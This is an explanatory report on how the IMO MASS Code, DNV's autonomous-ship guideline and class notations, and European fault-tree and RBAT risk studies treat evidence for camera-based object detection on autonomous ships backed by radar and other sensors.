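The IMO's code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code, is the closest thing to an international rulebook for such ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 that would enter into force in January 2032. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) calls that the earliest date and notes that the schedule may change.

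The Code sets goals and leaves the choice of technology to the builder. Chapter 16 requires an autonomous navigation system to maintain "adequate situational awareness" and to continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation. The chapter does not list sensors or set a minimum detection rate for a camera, a radar or a human lookout. Existing rules on radar and AIS still apply. The builder and the flag State (the country that registers the ship) have to agree on criteria for making the ship as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be.

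Several provisions favour backing one channel with another. The IMO calls for redundant subsystems that keep functions working when components fail, including when the failures are systematic. A second copy of the same detector would share the first one's systematic failures, so this provision is a reason to use different kinds of sensor. The Code also calls for independent layers of protection, in proportion to the risk.

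A builder can also meet a requirement partly with equipment that already conforms to IMO rules, as long as the remaining parts meet the Code's expected performance. An approved radar could qualify as such equipment. The camera detector would have to meet the Code's expected performance, because IMO has no comparable performance standard for such detectors.

Other provisions limit what the builder can claim. The risk assessment should cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, which for the ferry would include heavy rain. The builder should also verify that protective measures work, so if the risk assessment lists radar as the protection against camera misses, the builder has to show that radar detects the vessels the camera misses. Simulation can supply part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale tests.

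Under Chapter 8, each autonomous system should also operate within its operational design domain, the conditions its designers intended it for, and be able to detect whether it is doing so. A camera system might recognise fog or darkness, but a type of boat missing from its training images is much harder to recognise. Comparing the camera's output with radar helps only if radar can detect the boat.

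The same chapter comes closest to giving credit for diverse sensors. If one system leaves its design domain, the ship may continue in a "degraded state" as long as the ship as a whole stays within its operating limits. A ferry with a fogged camera lens could continue on radar in waters where radar is sufficient. This gives credit for the other sensors during the voyage but doesn't reduce the evidence the builder needs beforehand.

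The Code's software chapter calls for testing and assurance throughout the software's life, and has no separate rules for trained networks. Software changes, which would include retraining a camera detector, should also lead the operator to re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes how and where the ship will work.

The chapters on risk, design, software and navigation don't lower the evidence required for one sensor when another covers the same hazard. The footnotes refer to IEC 61508, which has a rule for combining two independent elements. A builder could propose using that rule, but the reference alone doesn't oblige the flag State to accept the result.

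The IMO plans an experience-building phase to collect information on autonomous ships, including operational data, before it makes the Code binding. If governments ask for data on encounters and missed detections by sensor and type of vessel, the binding version could be more specific about detection.

### DNV's guideline and class notations

Ocean News' *DNV Celebrates Advances in Ship Autonomy* dates DNV's guideline for autonomous ships, CG-0264, to 2018. The 2021 edition, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships*, sets out the main principles and a process for approving new technology. It builds on the IMO's procedure for approving alternatives to existing rules. DNV acts as a third-party verifier for the flag State and the builder, and aims to make these vessels at least as safe as conventional ones.

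Since January 2025 DNV has also offered class notations called Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS). A class notation is a label on a ship's certificate that shows which additional rules the ship meets. Vogler, Sames and colleagues describe four categories: navigation, machinery and engineering, safety functions, and operations specific to the ship's mission. Qualifiers give the mode of operation and where people control the ship from. According to Ocean News' *DNV Launches Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships Class Notations*, the modes range from remote control and decision support to supervised and full autonomy.

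The AROS notations combine the guideline's risk assessment with functional requirements, an approach DNV calls "deliberately flexible". This flexibility lets a builder argue that radar reduces the demands on the camera. It also means that an outsider can't tell from an AROS notation alone how much evidence supported the detector. To show that, DNV or the builder would have to publish the detection targets and test results.

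### Fault trees and protective layers in European studies

In SAFEMASS, a 2020 study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, Øie and colleagues at DNV examined how autonomous ships might fail. They considered three uncrewed ships supervised by two operators ashore. After a two-day workshop with industry experts, they built a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through combinations of failures.

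In the branch for an undetected object, the ship's system fails only if radar, lidar, AIS and camera all fail to detect it. If each missed 10% of objects independently, all four would miss one in 10,000. But only radar and camera can detect a motorboat that has no AIS and is beyond the lidar's range, and they would both miss one in 100 such boats.

The tree also gives poor visibility and software limitations as the two causes of failure in all four channels. Poor visibility is a strange cause for AIS, since fog doesn't stop radio messages. More importantly, shared causes make it wrong to multiply the four miss rates. Øie and colleagues didn't multiply them. They had no valid data for the events and didn't trust expert judgement for reliable estimates. They also stopped dividing events into smaller ones when the smaller events became too strongly correlated.

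They recommend using several independent detection systems of different types, so that a failure in one doesn't prevent detection. They also recommend testing the classification system before deployment and providing reliable scores that show how accurate its classifications are. They don't suggest that backing the detector with other systems makes the tests or scores unnecessary.

The study also shows why an operator ashore is a weak substitute for evidence that the detector works. The operator has three ships to watch and receives no alarm if the system misses a boat and doesn't detect the error. Even after an alarm, the operator largely depends on the same data as the software. Øie and colleagues therefore recommend that at least two systems each be able to give the operator a picture good enough for detection and classification.

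The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), a later method, gives more explicit credit for independent protection. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* proposed it for a 2023 IMO meeting, and the MASS Code later listed it among suitable methods for risk assessment. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer version than the one tested in 2022.

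RBAT allows a trade between independent protection and proof of the function itself. Assessors rate a risk by the severity of the worst outcome and the effectiveness of the protective layers, so they don't need failure probabilities. In one example from EMSA, a ship fails to slow down as it approaches a dock. An emergency stop and an emergency anchor are separate layers, and the assessors rate their combined effectiveness as high. If a risk remains unacceptable, the builder can instead try to show that the original function is reliable enough not to need such layers.

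The trade is harder to apply to a missed boat, because missing a boat does not itself trigger an emergency stop. The 2022 report warns that built-in fault detection can suffer from the same software weakness as the function it protects, and credits it with only moderate protection. It adds that some silent failures may be found only when a higher-level system compares functionally different subsystems. On the ferry, a radar tracker separate from the camera software could make that comparison possible.

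The report's short-sea cargo concept shows the difference between a spare and an independent check. The ship has two synchronised control systems, and one takes over if the other fails. If both run the same camera detector, this protects against a computer failure but not against the detector failing to recognise a kayak. The operators also get data from extra sensors outside the ship's own perception system, and radar and AIS data from shore. These are more plausibly a separate layer, except for objects that only a camera can identify.

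### Layered sensing and evidence for the network

Developers have a good case for judging the perception system as a whole. In tests on *milliAmpere*, no single sensor was reliable in both environments, and conventional ships also rely on radar, AIS and human lookouts together. If assessors required a camera detector to meet the whole ship's target alone, builders might leave the camera off, even though a mediocre detector can find some boats that the radar misses.

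Assessors have good reason to ask for direct evidence too, because radar and AIS don't show how well the detector performs on swimmers, low kayaks or black shapes on a mast. A strong overall result can also hide poor performance on these objects, so the builder has to test the detector on them directly.

The amount of evidence it is reasonable to ask for depends on what the camera changes on the ship. If it only adds detections while the radar, the crew's lookout and the speed limits stay the same, the builder mainly has to show that its false alarms don't cause dangerous manoeuvres or distract the crew. If the absence of a camera detection can lower the system's confidence in a radar track, the builder also needs measured detection rates, because a poor detector could then make the ship less safe than it would be with radar alone.

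The builder has the most to prove when the camera replaces the human lookout. A person on the bridge could see a swimmer, or recognise a tug's diamond shape and stay clear of the towline. A builder who removes that person has to show that the camera and its network can do both, and the radar's certificate is not evidence that they can.
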